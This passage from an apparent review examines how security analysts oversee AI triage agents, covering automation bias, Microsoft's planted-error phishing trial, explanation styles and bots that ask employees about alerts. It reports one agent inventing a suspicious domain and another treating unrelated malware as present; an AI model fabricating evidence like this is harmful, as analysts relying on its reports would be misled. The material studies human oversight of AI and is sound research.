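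Fok (2023) argues in *In Search of Verifiability* that an AI's explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. By that standard, screenshots help with some errors but not others. One analyst saw from a screenshot that a search had returned nothing because the agent had looked in only one kind of log. This is the empty-search problem that led agents in ALERT-BENCH to dismiss attacks.

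A genuine search result can also support a false conclusion. One alert linked to a page about a piece of malware as background reading. The agent looked up the malware and wrote its report as though it were on the university's machine, although nothing connected the two. The analyst rejected the verdict and closed the alert as benign. A screenshot of that lookup would be authentic but would not reveal the mistake. For the tunnel alerts, a screenshot can confirm which domain a machine contacted but not why somebody set up the tunnel.

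People may also leave the evidence unread. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. They trusted answers with citations more, but checked the citations on only 9.8% of those answers, even though checking only meant moving the mouse over a number to see a web address. The participants were members of the public with little at stake, while analysts put their names to their reports and had the screenshots in front of them. Analysts would probably check more often, but how much more is unknown.

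The university analysts kept at least some of the agent's screenshots on 95 of the 105 tickets that followed the change. This shows that they found the images useful for the report, but not that they examined them. They also added at least one image of their own on 51 of the 108 tickets, which is more telling because it suggests that they went to some source directly in nearly half of the cases.

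By questioning the agent, an analyst caught an error that would have been hard to see in the draft. On another tunnel alert, the agent named a suspicious domain that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The domain had the form of a real tunnel address, so it looked genuine. The analyst asked where it had come from and discovered that the agent had made it up.

### Did the analysts stay vigilant?

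Banstola and colleagues say their observations "seem to alleviate" the concern that analysts will trust AI too much. They point out that analysts wanted visual proof, changed verdicts and recommendations, and caught the invented domain. The analysts changed the verdict on 36 of the 108 tickets, so they clearly did not accept everything.

But 34 of those 36 changes made the verdict less severe. The other two changed an uncertain verdict to malicious. Analysts never changed a benign verdict, and the researchers saw no case where an analyst added an action or made one more severe. The study therefore shows that analysts will overrule an agent that seems too suspicious, but it provides almost no evidence that they will overrule one that is about to miss an attack, which is the more dangerous error.

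The analysts accepted all 38 benign drafts, but the records would look the same whether every draft was right or some were wrong and the analysts barely read them. No independent expert reinvestigated the tickets, and the analysts had seen the agent's draft before reaching their own verdicts. Even if an expert confirmed all 38, the true share of wrong benign drafts could plausibly be as high as 8%. Experiments in which researchers know the right answer are better for measuring missed errors.

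Similarly, the invented domain is weak evidence because one caught error doesn't show how many others went unnoticed. The researchers looked for fabrications in all 108 cases and recorded only this one, which is somewhat reassuring, though they could have missed some.

The circumstances also favoured caution. The SOC's managers limited access to analysts with at least six months' experience because newer staff might miss the agent's mistakes. Analysts chose which tickets to give it and may have avoided unusual ones. They used an experimental tool at their own risk, and Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that trust could change if the SOC adopted it officially. Near the end of the study, the analyst with the most tickets said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion", the researchers' name for the agent. This makes the early months a less reliable guide to later behaviour, although the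 analyst may still have been checking the agent's work.

The practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed were more worried. They expected that, as they delegated more to language models, their main concern would shift from false alarms to attacks missed through over-reliance. Most preferred assistance with triage to full automation. These are opinions, many of them about systems the participants had only imagined, but missed attacks are the error that the university study was least able to detect.

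*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar growth in acceptance at a multinational company. Two researchers spent six months with its SOC and built tools with the analysts for tasks such as writing searches and finding the root causes of incidents. The analysts moved from scepticism to sustained use, so the university's experience is probably not limited to students. However, the two studies share authors, and in both the researchers assessed tools they had built. Sustained use also shows only that people find a tool helpful, not that they catch its mistakes.

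### How much time did the agent save?

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent cut the time its three main users spent on a ticket by 30–50%. They recorded how long each ticket took from loading it into the agent to closing it, but had no such records for manual work, so they asked analysts how long tickets usually took by hand.

| Analyst | Tickets with the agent | Median time with the agent | Analyst's estimate for manual work |
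|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a new kind |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20–30 if complex |

The figures for A2 and A3 are consistent with a real saving. The recorded times include interruptions, so the work itself may have taken less time. A5's case is unclear because A5 reported saving ten minutes per ticket but said a routine ticket takes only eight. The claim makes sense only if most of A5's tickets were complex. People are also poor at remembering how long routine tasks take, and analysts may have picked tickets that suited the agent.

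The pilot timed both methods, but its two researchers did all the work themselves, on only eight tickets. They worked each ticket once by hand and once with the agent, alternating which came first. The total time was 105 minutes by hand and 68 with the agent, a saving of 36%. The agent appeared to save 56% when manual work came first but only 4% when the agent came first, because a person already knows the case the second time. Alternating the order should roughly balance this effect, so a saving of about a third is plausible for these tickets. A2 said the time saved on "boring procedural tasks" allowed deeper analysis. If so, part of the benefit may be better investigations, which the timings don't measure.

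### What 45 analysts asked a chatbot

At the university, every draft contained a verdict whether or not the analyst wanted one. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied what analysts ask for when they can choose. It examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 from May 2023 to March 2024. The analysts made the decisions themselves after the model answered.

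The largest group of queries, 31%, was about computer commands. Analysts typically pasted one in and asked what it did. Another 22% asked the model to write or improve text such as an incident description, and 11% were about code and search patterns. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Of the roughly 950 queries about commands, 3% asked for a verdict, and these came from just seven analysts.

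A few heavy users produced most of the data. One analyst sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 used the model only lightly. When Singh and colleagues recounted the tasks without the heaviest users, the two most common stayed the same. The ranking is therefore fairly reliable for this company, although all 45 analysts had volunteered to try the model.

Singh and colleagues attribute the low demand for verdicts to analysts wanting to keep control of the decision. CSIRO, whose researchers led the analysis, likewise says that analysts preferred evidence and context. They may be right, but the limits on GPT-4's information offer a simpler explanation. GPT-4 had no access to the SOC's systems or the internet, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential information. It could explain a command but had little basis for judging whether an administrator had a good reason to run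 it. Analysts who understood this would ask for explanations even if they would have welcomed a reliable verdict.

An explanation can also contain a judgement that the analyst did not ask for. GPT-4's answers about commands often pointed out suspicious behaviour, described the risks and recommended next steps. An analyst who asked only what a command did could still have adopted the model's judgement of it. The study did not measure whether the answers were right or whether they changed any decisions. One analyst stopped using the model after two wrong answers in a row, while two others kept using it for months despite apparent mistakes.

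Singh and colleagues recommend that investigation tools show evidence and leave out the verdict by default. The university analysts kept the agent's evidence far more often than its conclusions, which gives this recommendation some support. But a draft without a verdict would also lack the word "uncertain", which may prompt analysts to look more closely. Neither study compared drafts with and without a verdict, so it is unclear which would lead analysts to miss fewer attacks.

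## Do analysts notice when the AI is wrong?

Analysts often don't notice when the AI is wrong. In a Microsoft trial, professional analysts missed 46% of the phishing emails that an AI agent had wrongly labelled harmless, while analysts working without the agent missed 17% of such emails. Banstola and colleagues could not count such misses at the university SOC, so the evidence comes mainly from experiments in which researchers plant the errors.

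### Acting on bad advice and missing what nobody flagged

Automation bias leads people to act on wrong advice (errors of commission) and to overlook problems because the machine did not flag them (errors of omission). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that people made both kinds of error with older automation in aviation and similar monitoring work.

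If an AI mistakes the helpdesk's AnyDesk session for an intrusion and the analyst disables the account, the analyst has made an error of commission, and somebody will soon complain. If the AI ranks an intruder's session so low that the analyst never opens the alert, the analyst has made an error of omission. A wrong "benign" label combines the two, because the analyst follows explicit advice and misses an attack.

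Bengio and colleagues cite *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that the bias persists with AI. In the experiment, 2,784 crowdworkers checked greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Participants caught 82% of the figures with mistyped digits and 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column, but just 31% of the errors they could recognise only by understanding the rules for reporting emissions.

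Half of the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They missed more errors than the other participants, which is the result Bengio and colleagues emphasise. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. Attitudes mattered more, as people who viewed AI favourably missed more errors than sceptics did.

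Everyone in the experiment saw the AI's suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many errors people would have made without them. The results for one table suggest that participants' lack of knowledge mattered at least as much as their deference to the AI. The AI's figure for that table was correct, but only 21% of participants accepted it. Confirming the figure took some knowledge of the reporting rules, but people who trusted the AI whenever they were unsure would have done well.

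Crowdworkers also have little at stake, and people with relevant training seem harder to mislead. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. It estimates that when the task was easy and the AI's advice was wrong, 8.3% of cadets would follow the advice, against 18.2% of the public. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25%. They changed a correct judgement to match the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and time pressure did not affect how often this happened. The 560 include cases in which the AI was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher. The AI's advice also led the experts to correct 29 wrong judgements.

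*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the same pattern across a larger group of experiments. Nine found automation bias. The four that did not all used experts on tasks that suited their work, and the studies that did find bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. Security analysts might therefore resist bad advice fairly well.

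### Planting errors in front of 167 analysts

Many companies ask employees to report suspicious emails. Most of these emails turn out to be harmless, but somebody has to check them, and Microsoft sells an AI agent that labels them as malicious or not. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested how the agent affects the people who do this work. Bono is employed by Microsoft. The 167 participants were security analysts from outside the company, and about a quarter of them had less than a year's experience. Bono randomly divided them into three groups:

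- The control group (52 analysts) saw emails in random order and worked without AI.
- The "Aware" group (56 analysts) saw the emails that the agent had labelled malicious first, and could read each verdict and a short explanation.
- The "Blind" group (59 analysts) saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but nothing told them that an AI was involved.

The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which 11 were malicious. The agent had labelled all 93 correctly, so Bono created errors by reversing the verdict on some emails and replacing the explanation. For example, an email that impersonated Microsoft 365 received the explanation for a harmless email from Microsoft 365. Bono checked that no detail in the explanation obviously conflicted with the email.

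Each analyst classified 25 emails. The agent correctly labelled four of the five attacks and 19 of the 20 harmless emails. It labelled the other attack "not malicious" and the other harmless email malicious. Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Those rates were accurate for these 25 emails. Analysts could examine screenshots, message text, links and attachments, but they could not question the recipient. The agent asked the analysts no questions, and they made every decision themselves. Their pay depended on speed and accuracy, and a correctly identified attack earned four times as many points as a correctly identified harmless email.

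The table gives the share of answers that matched the agent's verdict. The control group never saw the verdicts, so its figures show how often analysts would have reached the same answer anyway.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Matched, Aware group | Matched, control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Malicious (right) | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless | Not malicious (right) | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 54% | 48% |
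| Attack | Not malicious (wrong) | 46% | 17% |

Each analyst saw only one attack with the wrong verdict, so the last row compares about 26 of 56 people with 9 of 52. The gap of 29 percentage points is too large to attribute to chance, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 46 points.

For harmless emails that the agent had labelled malicious, the gap was only six points and not statistically significant. Bono concludes that analysts do not accept malicious verdicts without checking them. The timings give this some support, since the Aware group spent 2.8 minutes on each malicious email, compared with 1.9 in the control group. (The paper gives these times in seconds but presumably means minutes, because nobody could inspect 25 emails in under a minute.) However, the groups were too small to settle the matter. The data are compatible with the agent's wrong malicious verdicts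 having no effect, but also with their misleading an extra 24% of analysts.

### Was it bias or good sense?

The agent's "not malicious" verdicts made analysts more likely to call an email harmless, whether or not it was. The odds of that answer were about three times as high in the Aware group as in the control group for harmless emails, and about four times as high for attacks. The verdicts therefore did not help analysts tell attacks from harmless emails among those the agent had judged "not malicious".

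That was a reasonable response to what Bono had told them. If 95% of "not malicious" verdicts are right, an analyst should demand stronger evidence before contradicting one. It also improved their expected score. Under the trial's scoring, analysts would score an average of 18.5 points across the 20 emails with that verdict at the Aware group's rates, and 15.7 at the control group's, because the extra correct answers on harmless emails outweighed the extra missed attacks.

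A SOC should score the errors differently. With this mix of emails, the Aware group's greater trust does more harm than good once a missed attack is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm, and in the earlier worked example it was 33 times as bad. The analysts may have responded sensibly to their instructions and pay but still been less careful than a SOC would want.

The order of the emails may also explain some of the misses. In the Aware group, the attack with the wrong verdict always came after the five emails that the agent had flagged, so analysts might have relaxed or grown tired by the time they reached it. In the control group, it could come anywhere. The Blind group saw the same order as the Aware group but without the verdicts, so its miss rate on these attacks could settle the question, but Bono doesn't report it.

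### Should anyone review the benign verdicts?

Microsoft's product closes the emails that the agent labels "not malicious", so analysts never see them. Bono calls this the resolve-benign protocol and argues that the trial supports it. Bono's reasoning is that analysts usually agree with such verdicts even when the verdicts are wrong, so human review takes a lot of time and adds little protection.

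Bono calculates that analysts who use the agent and review only the flagged emails find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as analysts without it. About four-fifths of that gain comes from having fewer emails to read, and the rest from the verdicts and explanations. But the figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, because it made none on the original 93 emails. Only 11 of those were attacks, and an agent that catches 72% of attacks could plausibly catch all 11. Bono says that in Microsoft's own tests on large samples, the agent caught close to 80% of attacks, and close to 80% of its malicious verdicts were right. If 80% of malicious verdicts are right, the gain falls from 6.5-fold to fivefold.

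Attacks found per minute is also a poor measure of safety. Bono's formula for analysts working with the agent leaves out the share of attacks that the agent misses. An agent that flagged only the most obvious tenth of attacks could score as well as one that flagged them all, because analysts would spend no time on the attacks it missed.

Bono measures protection separately, using recall, the share of attacks caught. If the agent itself catches 80% of attacks and nobody reviews the emails it clears, recall averages 70%, compared with 79% for the control group. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates the loss at four points, calls it statistically insignificant and concludes that the productivity gain doesn't reduce protection. The data don't justify that conclusion, because they are also compatible with a loss of about 15 points. One of the trial's research questions was whether recall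 would stay within a narrow margin of the manual result, such as three points.

Bono doesn't report what would happen if analysts used the agent but reviewed every email. The rates in the trial make it possible to calculate this:

- with benign verdicts closed unseen, recall = 0.8 × 0.88 = 0.70
- with everything reviewed, recall = 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.81

The additional term is the share of attacks that the agent misses (one fifth) multiplied by the share of those missed attacks that analysts caught despite the wrong verdict (54%). The next table extends the calculation to false alarms and time for the trial's 25 emails, 20 of them harmless. The last time in the table is an estimate based on Bono's productivity figures.

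| Workflow | Attacks caught | Harmless emails labelled as attacks (of 20) | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 82% | 7.1 | 57 minutes |
| AI verdicts, everything reviewed | 81% | 3.2 | 50 minutes |
| AI verdicts, benign ones closed unseen | 70% | 0.5 | about 15 minutes |

If the SOC closes emails that the agent judges benign without an analyst reviewing them, it saves about 35 minutes per 25 emails but misses 11 more attacks in every 100. Analysts are still a useful check on the agent, even though they are biased towards its verdict, because they catch just over half of its wrong benign verdicts.

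Reviewing the agent's benign verdicts is worth the time only if the agent misses enough attacks. In the trial's queues, where a fifth of emails were attacks, review would take about 65 minutes for each additional attack caught. At the 12% rate among emails that Microsoft employees reported, it would take about two hours. Analysts would also raise some false alarms, and counting 30 minutes for each, as in the earlier worked example, brings the total to roughly 400 minutes per attack. That is well below the 1,000 minutes the example assigned to a missed attack, so review would be worthwhile unless the agent caught more than about 92% of attacks. The 30-minute and 1,000-minute figures are invented, but a SOC can substitute its own.

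A better argument for the protocol than Bono's is that many SOCs have more reports than they can read. A team with an hour and a long backlog will catch far more attacks by checking only flagged emails than by reading 25 emails thoroughly and leaving the rest unopened. Even in Bono's least favourable scenario, with the agent at 80% and a fifth of emails malicious, analysts find three times as many attacks per minute this way. The protocol is harder to defend in a SOC that already reads every report.

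A SOC could also have people review the emails that the agent labelled benign, without showing them its verdicts. If they matched the control group and caught 83% of the attacks that the agent had missed, total recall would rise to 87%, higher than in any of the three workflows above. However, they would presumably also raise as many false alarms as the control group, which labelled about a third of ordinary harmless emails as attacks.

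These rates don't apply directly to network alerts. A reported email contains much of the evidence needed to judge it, and Bono gave analysts all the evidence in one folder. The AnyDesk alert contains almost none, so an analyst who doubted the AI's verdict would have to look for evidence elsewhere. That extra effort might make analysts challenge verdicts less often. Attacks are also far rarer among network alerts. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) compared sets of alarms in which 50% and 86% were false, both low shares for a SOC. At 86%, participants worked 40% more slowly and their precision was 47% lower, but the share of real attacks they recognised did not differ significantly.

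### Do explanations help people find the errors?

An explanation should give an analyst something to check. The explanations in Microsoft's trial did not prevent the misses, but Bono had chosen them to fit the wrong verdicts, and real errors may come with less convincing ones. The trial also had no group that saw verdicts without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations helped or hurt.

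Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four ways of explaining an AI's recommendations. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each classified 16 simulated alerts, four in each style, and every alert came with a recommendation. One style showed the AI's confidence as a bar, and another gave a rationale of two or three sentences. A third, the counterfactual style, stated what would have changed the recommendation, for example that the alert would have had a lower priority if the outside address were not on a list of known threats. The fourth, a hybrid, showed a confidence bar and a rationale that people could open.

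| Explanation style | Correct decisions | Average time | Reported workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

The difference between the best and worst styles is about 17 correct answers out of 96. Rajhans varied the order of the styles between participants, so practice is unlikely to explain the difference. This is good evidence that the form of an explanation affects decisions. But every participant saw some explanation with every alert, so the study can't show that explanations are better than none. Rajhans also doesn't report how often the AI was wrong or how people did on those alerts. A style could raise accuracy by persuading people to accept recommendations that were mostly right, which would make them worse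 at catching errors.

Some of the other measures are less relevant than they sound. Participants changed their first answer most often with the hybrid style, in 23% of cases. Rajhans calls these reversals justified, but the study counted every change of mind, including changes from right to wrong. The "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire about how much people trusted the system, so it doesn't measure whether their trust matched the AI's accuracy. Participants read written rationales quickly and sometimes accepted them uncritically, and Rajhans found that novices trusted them too much. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software.

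Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment that would answer the question more directly. Senior and junior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model, and the researchers would vary the model's reasoning, source citations and confidence indicators. If the researchers also planted wrong verdicts, as Bono did, they could measure which kinds of explanation help analysts notice them.

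Helping analysts collect evidence is another possible safeguard. In the field study by Kersten and colleagues, five junior analysts investigated alerts without the four-tab tool described earlier. About a year later, four new recruits used the tool on 18 of the same alerts, for a total of 36 investigations. The recruits looked for related alerts in all 20 of their investigations of attack alerts, while the earlier analysts did so in half of theirs. The recruits also needed fewer steps to investigate an attack alert, typically 5.5 instead of 8, and rarely dismissed any alert based on a single finding.

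Those are good habits for checking an AI's verdict, but the tool gives no verdict, so the experiment could not test whether analysts would correct a wrong one. The paper also doesn't report whether the analysts' own classifications were right. It reports only that following the same checklist raised the odds of a correct classification by 167% in an earlier study. That increase corresponds to a gap in accuracy of ten percentage points at the Eindhoven SOC, which the checklist may not have caused.

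### What analysts say they want

More studies ask analysts what they think of explanations than test whether explanations improve their decisions, and the analysts' opinions don't show that they do. Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 SOC practitioners and interviewed 24. They showed people example dashboards and explanations and asked what they found useful. Most interviewees wanted a short reason for the alert and a recommended next step, with technical detail available later. They also wanted local context, such as similar past incidents or whether a user normally logged in at that hour. One complained that a popular detection tool lacked "the organizational perspective".

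Participants were willing to accept less accurate AI output if its explanation seemed relevant and cited evidence. Rastogi and colleagues present this as a reason to provide better explanations, but it also suggests that analysts could accept wrong output because its explanation seems relevant, as Bono's planted explanations did.

The paper also proposes a curve in which trust rises with the amount of detail and then falls as analysts become overloaded. The researchers derived it by scoring interview statements for trust and for the complexity of the explanation. The 20 scores they print show no fall, with average trust at 4.8 out of 10 for low complexity, 6.5 for medium and 8.3 for high. The researchers say they left some data out for lack of space, so the missing scores may show the decline. Whether or not the curve holds, trust is useful only when the AI is right.

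Rastogi and colleagues mention one trial of their proposed display, which varies its explanations by the analyst's role. Analysts triaged ten alerts, and the average time fell from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes. The paper doesn't state how many people took part or whether they classified the alerts correctly. It does report that the analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, up from 64%. That would be an improvement only if the model's confidence were reliable, because trusting a model that was confident but wrong would also count as a match.

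In *Towards XAI in the SOC*, an earlier interview study, Eriksson and Grov showed ten SOC staff two common methods for listing the features that most influenced a model's prediction. One participant said the lists included values "I never would have thought of checking". Others wanted to know more about how the model worked before relying on it. Such a list can show that a model relied on something irrelevant, but it can't supply a fact the model never received.

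Analysts' preferences may also conflict with designs in which people and AI share a decision. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts about two stages of incident response. The analysts preferred tasks to be either entirely human or entirely automated and showed little interest in anything between. The resolve-benign protocol, in which software closes some cases alone and people decide the rest, comes closer to that preference than a classifier that asks an analyst for context and then makes the decision. However, the survey measured preferences, and analysts might feel differently about answering one short question.

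The practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed were more concerned about over-reliance than invented content, and one argued for tuning language models to err towards false alarms. Judging by Bono's figures, this could work even if analysts stay just as biased. Analysts caught 88% of the attacks that the agent had flagged but only 54% of those it had cleared, so flagging an attack that it would otherwise have cleared raises the chance of detection by 34 percentage points. Flagging a harmless email by mistake raises the chance of a false alarm by 40 points. With the costs in the worked example, the SOC would benefit as long as the agent flagged fewer than about 25 additional harmless emails for each additional attack.

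## How reliable are the answers people give to a request for context?

People who answer a context request can be wrong, so a classifier should treat an answer as evidence with its own error rate. In the earlier worked example, asking was worthwhile only if people wrongly answered "yes" in fewer than about 75% of attacks. Slack and Dropbox, which pioneered asking employees about alerts, described their systems in detail but gave no error rates. The best available figures come from studies of login notifications, records of fraudulent login prompts, and an experiment in which analysts had to explain their decisions.

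### "Did you do this?"

Slack's *Distributed Security Alerting* describes a bot that the company was using by 2016. When the monitoring system detects suspicious activity, such as a sensitive command run on a server, the bot messages the employee whose account was used. If the employee acknowledges the activity, the bot sends a prompt to their phone, and approving that prompt closes the alert. If the employee denies the activity or doesn't reply within a few minutes, the bot escalates the alert to the security team. Some actions go to the security team whatever the employee replies.

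Slack reasoned that even a well-staffed SOC often can't tell whether an event is a problem without contacting somebody. The bot contacts the person most likely to know, soon enough that they should still remember what they were doing.

Dropbox's *Meet Securitybot* describes a similar bot, which the company released as open-source software in 2017. The bot asks employees whether they performed the flagged action and why. If an employee denies it, the bot alerts the security team immediately. The team sees other replies beside the alerts in an hourly or daily review and can question a "yes" then, whereas at Slack a confirmed "yes" usually closes the alert.

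These bots follow fixed rules and use no AI classifier. Elastic has a similar workflow for alerts that its staff have tagged for distribution. The user's reply leads to either further questions or escalation. GitLab (2024) also has a module that lets employees vouch for flagged activity.

Dropzone AI's AI Interviewer is closer to a true context request. An AI agent investigates the alert, messages the employee if it needs information that only they can provide, and follows up on vague or inconsistent replies. It then adds the transcript to its investigation report. Administrators choose which investigations can trigger an interview and whether somebody must approve it first. Dropzone says investigations typically take 3 to 10 minutes, including the interview, but gives no figures for how often employees answer correctly or the agent interprets their answers correctly.

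### When the login was somebody else's

Markert, Lassak and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications*, tested how people react when notified of a login they didn't make. They told 229 Americans that the study was about mental rotation, the ability to picture an object turning, and had them create an account for the tests. A week later, 110 logged in again and received an email about their own login. The other 119 received an email about a login from California, using Chrome on Windows, although nobody had logged in. Two days after the email, the researchers revealed the study's real purpose and asked people how they had reacted.

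Nobody changed their password after their own login. Of the 119 people who received the false notice, only 26 (22%) changed theirs. Another 11 (9%) said they did nothing because the login was their own. Most of the rest forgot the email, reacted without much thought, found it suspicious or didn't understand it.

The 22% is a poor estimate of how many people would tell a bot "that wasn't me", because the email asked for no reply and changing a password takes more effort than typing "no". 46 people said the account was or might be compromised, so more people recognised the problem than acted on it. Unanswered questions do little harm if the system escalates them, as Slack's does. The 11 people who said the login was theirs are more worrying, because a bot might have closed the alert on their word.

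With so few people, the true share of false claims could plausibly be from 5% to 16%. Markert and colleagues suspect that some of the 11 gave the answer they thought looked best. Others may have made an honest mistake, since the location and device in the notice matched those of 10 of the 119 participants. The account was also worth very little, so employees might take more care with a company server.

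Of the people who really had logged in, 55% gave that as their reason for doing nothing. If people answered "yes" to a bot at these two rates, 55% and 9%, a "yes" would cut the odds of an attack about sixfold. With the costs in the earlier worked example, it would justify closing an alert only if the chance of an attack had been below about 15% before the question.

In *Who is Trying to Access My Account?*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 258 people and interviewed 15 about security notices they had not triggered. Of those surveyed, 36% were unsure how to respond, and 65% would log in to look for suspicious activity but do nothing more if they found none. This check may miss an intruder who has only looked around the account.

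The survey also found that 46% of respondents suspected the notices were phishing, compared with 1% in the experiment by Markert and colleagues. The way the researchers asked probably explains part of this gap. Survey respondents could apparently choose more than one source for a notice, since 65% also attributed it to their service provider, whereas Markert's participants explained the email in their own words. Even so, a bot that messages employees unexpectedly about their accounts looks a lot like the scams that companies train them to ignore. Employees need to know in advance what a real question looks like and where it will appear.

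### Why a hijacked account can't vouch for itself

If an intruder controls an employee's chat account, the bot's question goes to the intruder, who would almost always answer that the activity was legitimate. Asking would then do more harm than good. Slack's bot therefore also sends a prompt to the employee's phone. An intruder who has only the chat account can acknowledge the alert but can't approve the prompt. If the intruder deletes the message, the bot receives no answer and the alert is escalated.

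The second channel fails if the employee approves the prompt without thinking. Companies have measured how often people do this when someone else tries to log in with their password. Weinert (2022) reports in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* that Microsoft's studies found about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA?* reports that users accepted 5% of the fraudulent prompts in 15,000 attacks recorded between June 2023 and May 2024. Most of those who accepted had received between one and five requests.

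These prompts were for logins rather than security alerts, but the mistake would be the same. A 5% approval rate is much better than having an intruder answer for the employee, but the risk grows with the number of employees targeted. If an intruder targeted 14 employees and each had a 5% chance of approving, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one would approve.

*Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications*, a fact sheet from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, recommends a stronger check, in which people enter a number shown on the login screen instead of tapping "approve". An alert bot could do the same by showing the number in the chat. An employee who had not seen the bot's question would then have no number to enter, so an absent-minded tap could not close the alert.

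Even a perfect second channel confirms only who is answering, and that person can still be mistaken. Dropzone describes a February 2023 attack on Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, in which an employee entered their login details on a fake page and later took a call from the attacker, who posed as IT staff. Coinbase's security team noticed unusual activity and used internal channels to contact the employee, who then ended the call. If a bot had asked the employee for context before then, they might have sincerely answered that they were dealing with the IT department.

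The same could happen with the AnyDesk alert. A server owner who fell for a fake support call may have started the program themselves, and could truthfully confirm this on their own phone. A bot that asked only "was it you?" would close the alert. It could discover the deception only by asking who requested the session and then checking with the helpdesk.

### Analysts can be right without knowing why

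A classifier may get better answers from an analyst, who understands alerts and can look things up. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in German-speaking Europe. Each analyst had half an hour to label six cases from the SOC's own records as real or false alarms and explain every decision in writing. They had their usual tools, including the SIEM and an asset inventory, but no AI.

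| Case | Paper's label | Correct labels (of 12) | Correct explanations (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | False alarm | 12 | 8 |
| Developer traffic that a firewall rule allows | False alarm | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked connection to an attacker's server | Real | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity check | False alarm | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated transmissions from a Wi-Fi device | False alarm | 9 | 3 |
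| Quarantined malicious script | Real | 10 | 4 |

The analysts labelled 60 of the 72 cases correctly (83%), but they gave a correct explanation for only about a third of those decisions. The paper's summary lists 22 correct explanations, while its case-by-case results add up to 23. On the two real attacks, the analysts gave the right label 19 times out of 24.

The score depends on how one case is labelled. The paper lists the Windows connectivity check as a false alarm, but a footnote calls the alarm real because this machine should never have produced such traffic. If the footnote is right, the nine analysts credited with a correct label were wrong and the other three were right, which lowers the total to 54 of 72, or 75%. The traffic is ordinary, so the correct label depends on what the machine is supposed to do.

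When a classifier asks for context, the analyst's explanation matters more than the label, because the classifier needs a fact it can use. Eleven analysts correctly dismissed the developer traffic, but only one could explain why it was harmless, and some admitted that it had just seemed normal. If a classifier had asked them why, it would usually have received a vague or mistaken reason. It might then have applied that reason to later alerts that the analysts would instinctively have judged differently.

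Moosmann and colleagues scored the explanations fairly strictly, rejecting any that merely repeated the alert's name or said that everything was normal. The analysts had about five minutes per case and no reward for doing well, so some may have known more than they wrote. They did best on the vulnerability scan, where the asset inventory identified the machine as a scanner. A narrow question such as "Is this address one of our scanners?" might therefore get better answers than "Why is this harmless?", although the study didn't test narrow questions.

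The analysts often complained of missing information, but nearly all of what they wanted was in the logs or the inventory. A classifier should therefore treat an analyst's "I couldn't find anything" as cautiously as an empty log search. It also couldn't simply give more weight to analysts who sounded confident or had long experience. One of the three weakest performers was highly confident and finished in 18 minutes, and a participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the poorest reasoning.

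### Stored answers go out of date

Saving each answer means nobody has to give it twice, but another analyst might have answered differently. In the experiment by Moosmann and colleagues, 12 analysts from the same SOC saw the same records, yet in three of the six cases at least two of them gave a different label from the majority. Chen, Long and Wang (2026) argue in *REFINE* that such differences can be legitimate because analysts may apply different standards or know different things. They don't measure how often analysts disagree, but they show how quickly lessons from past decisions can lose their value.

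Their system turns analysts' past decisions into written instructions for an AI agent. For each of four kinds of alert at a large company's SOC, it learned from 100 alerts and kept only instructions that caught every threat among them. The researchers then tested the instructions on 150 later alerts of the same kind, using the analysts' routine decisions as the correct answers.

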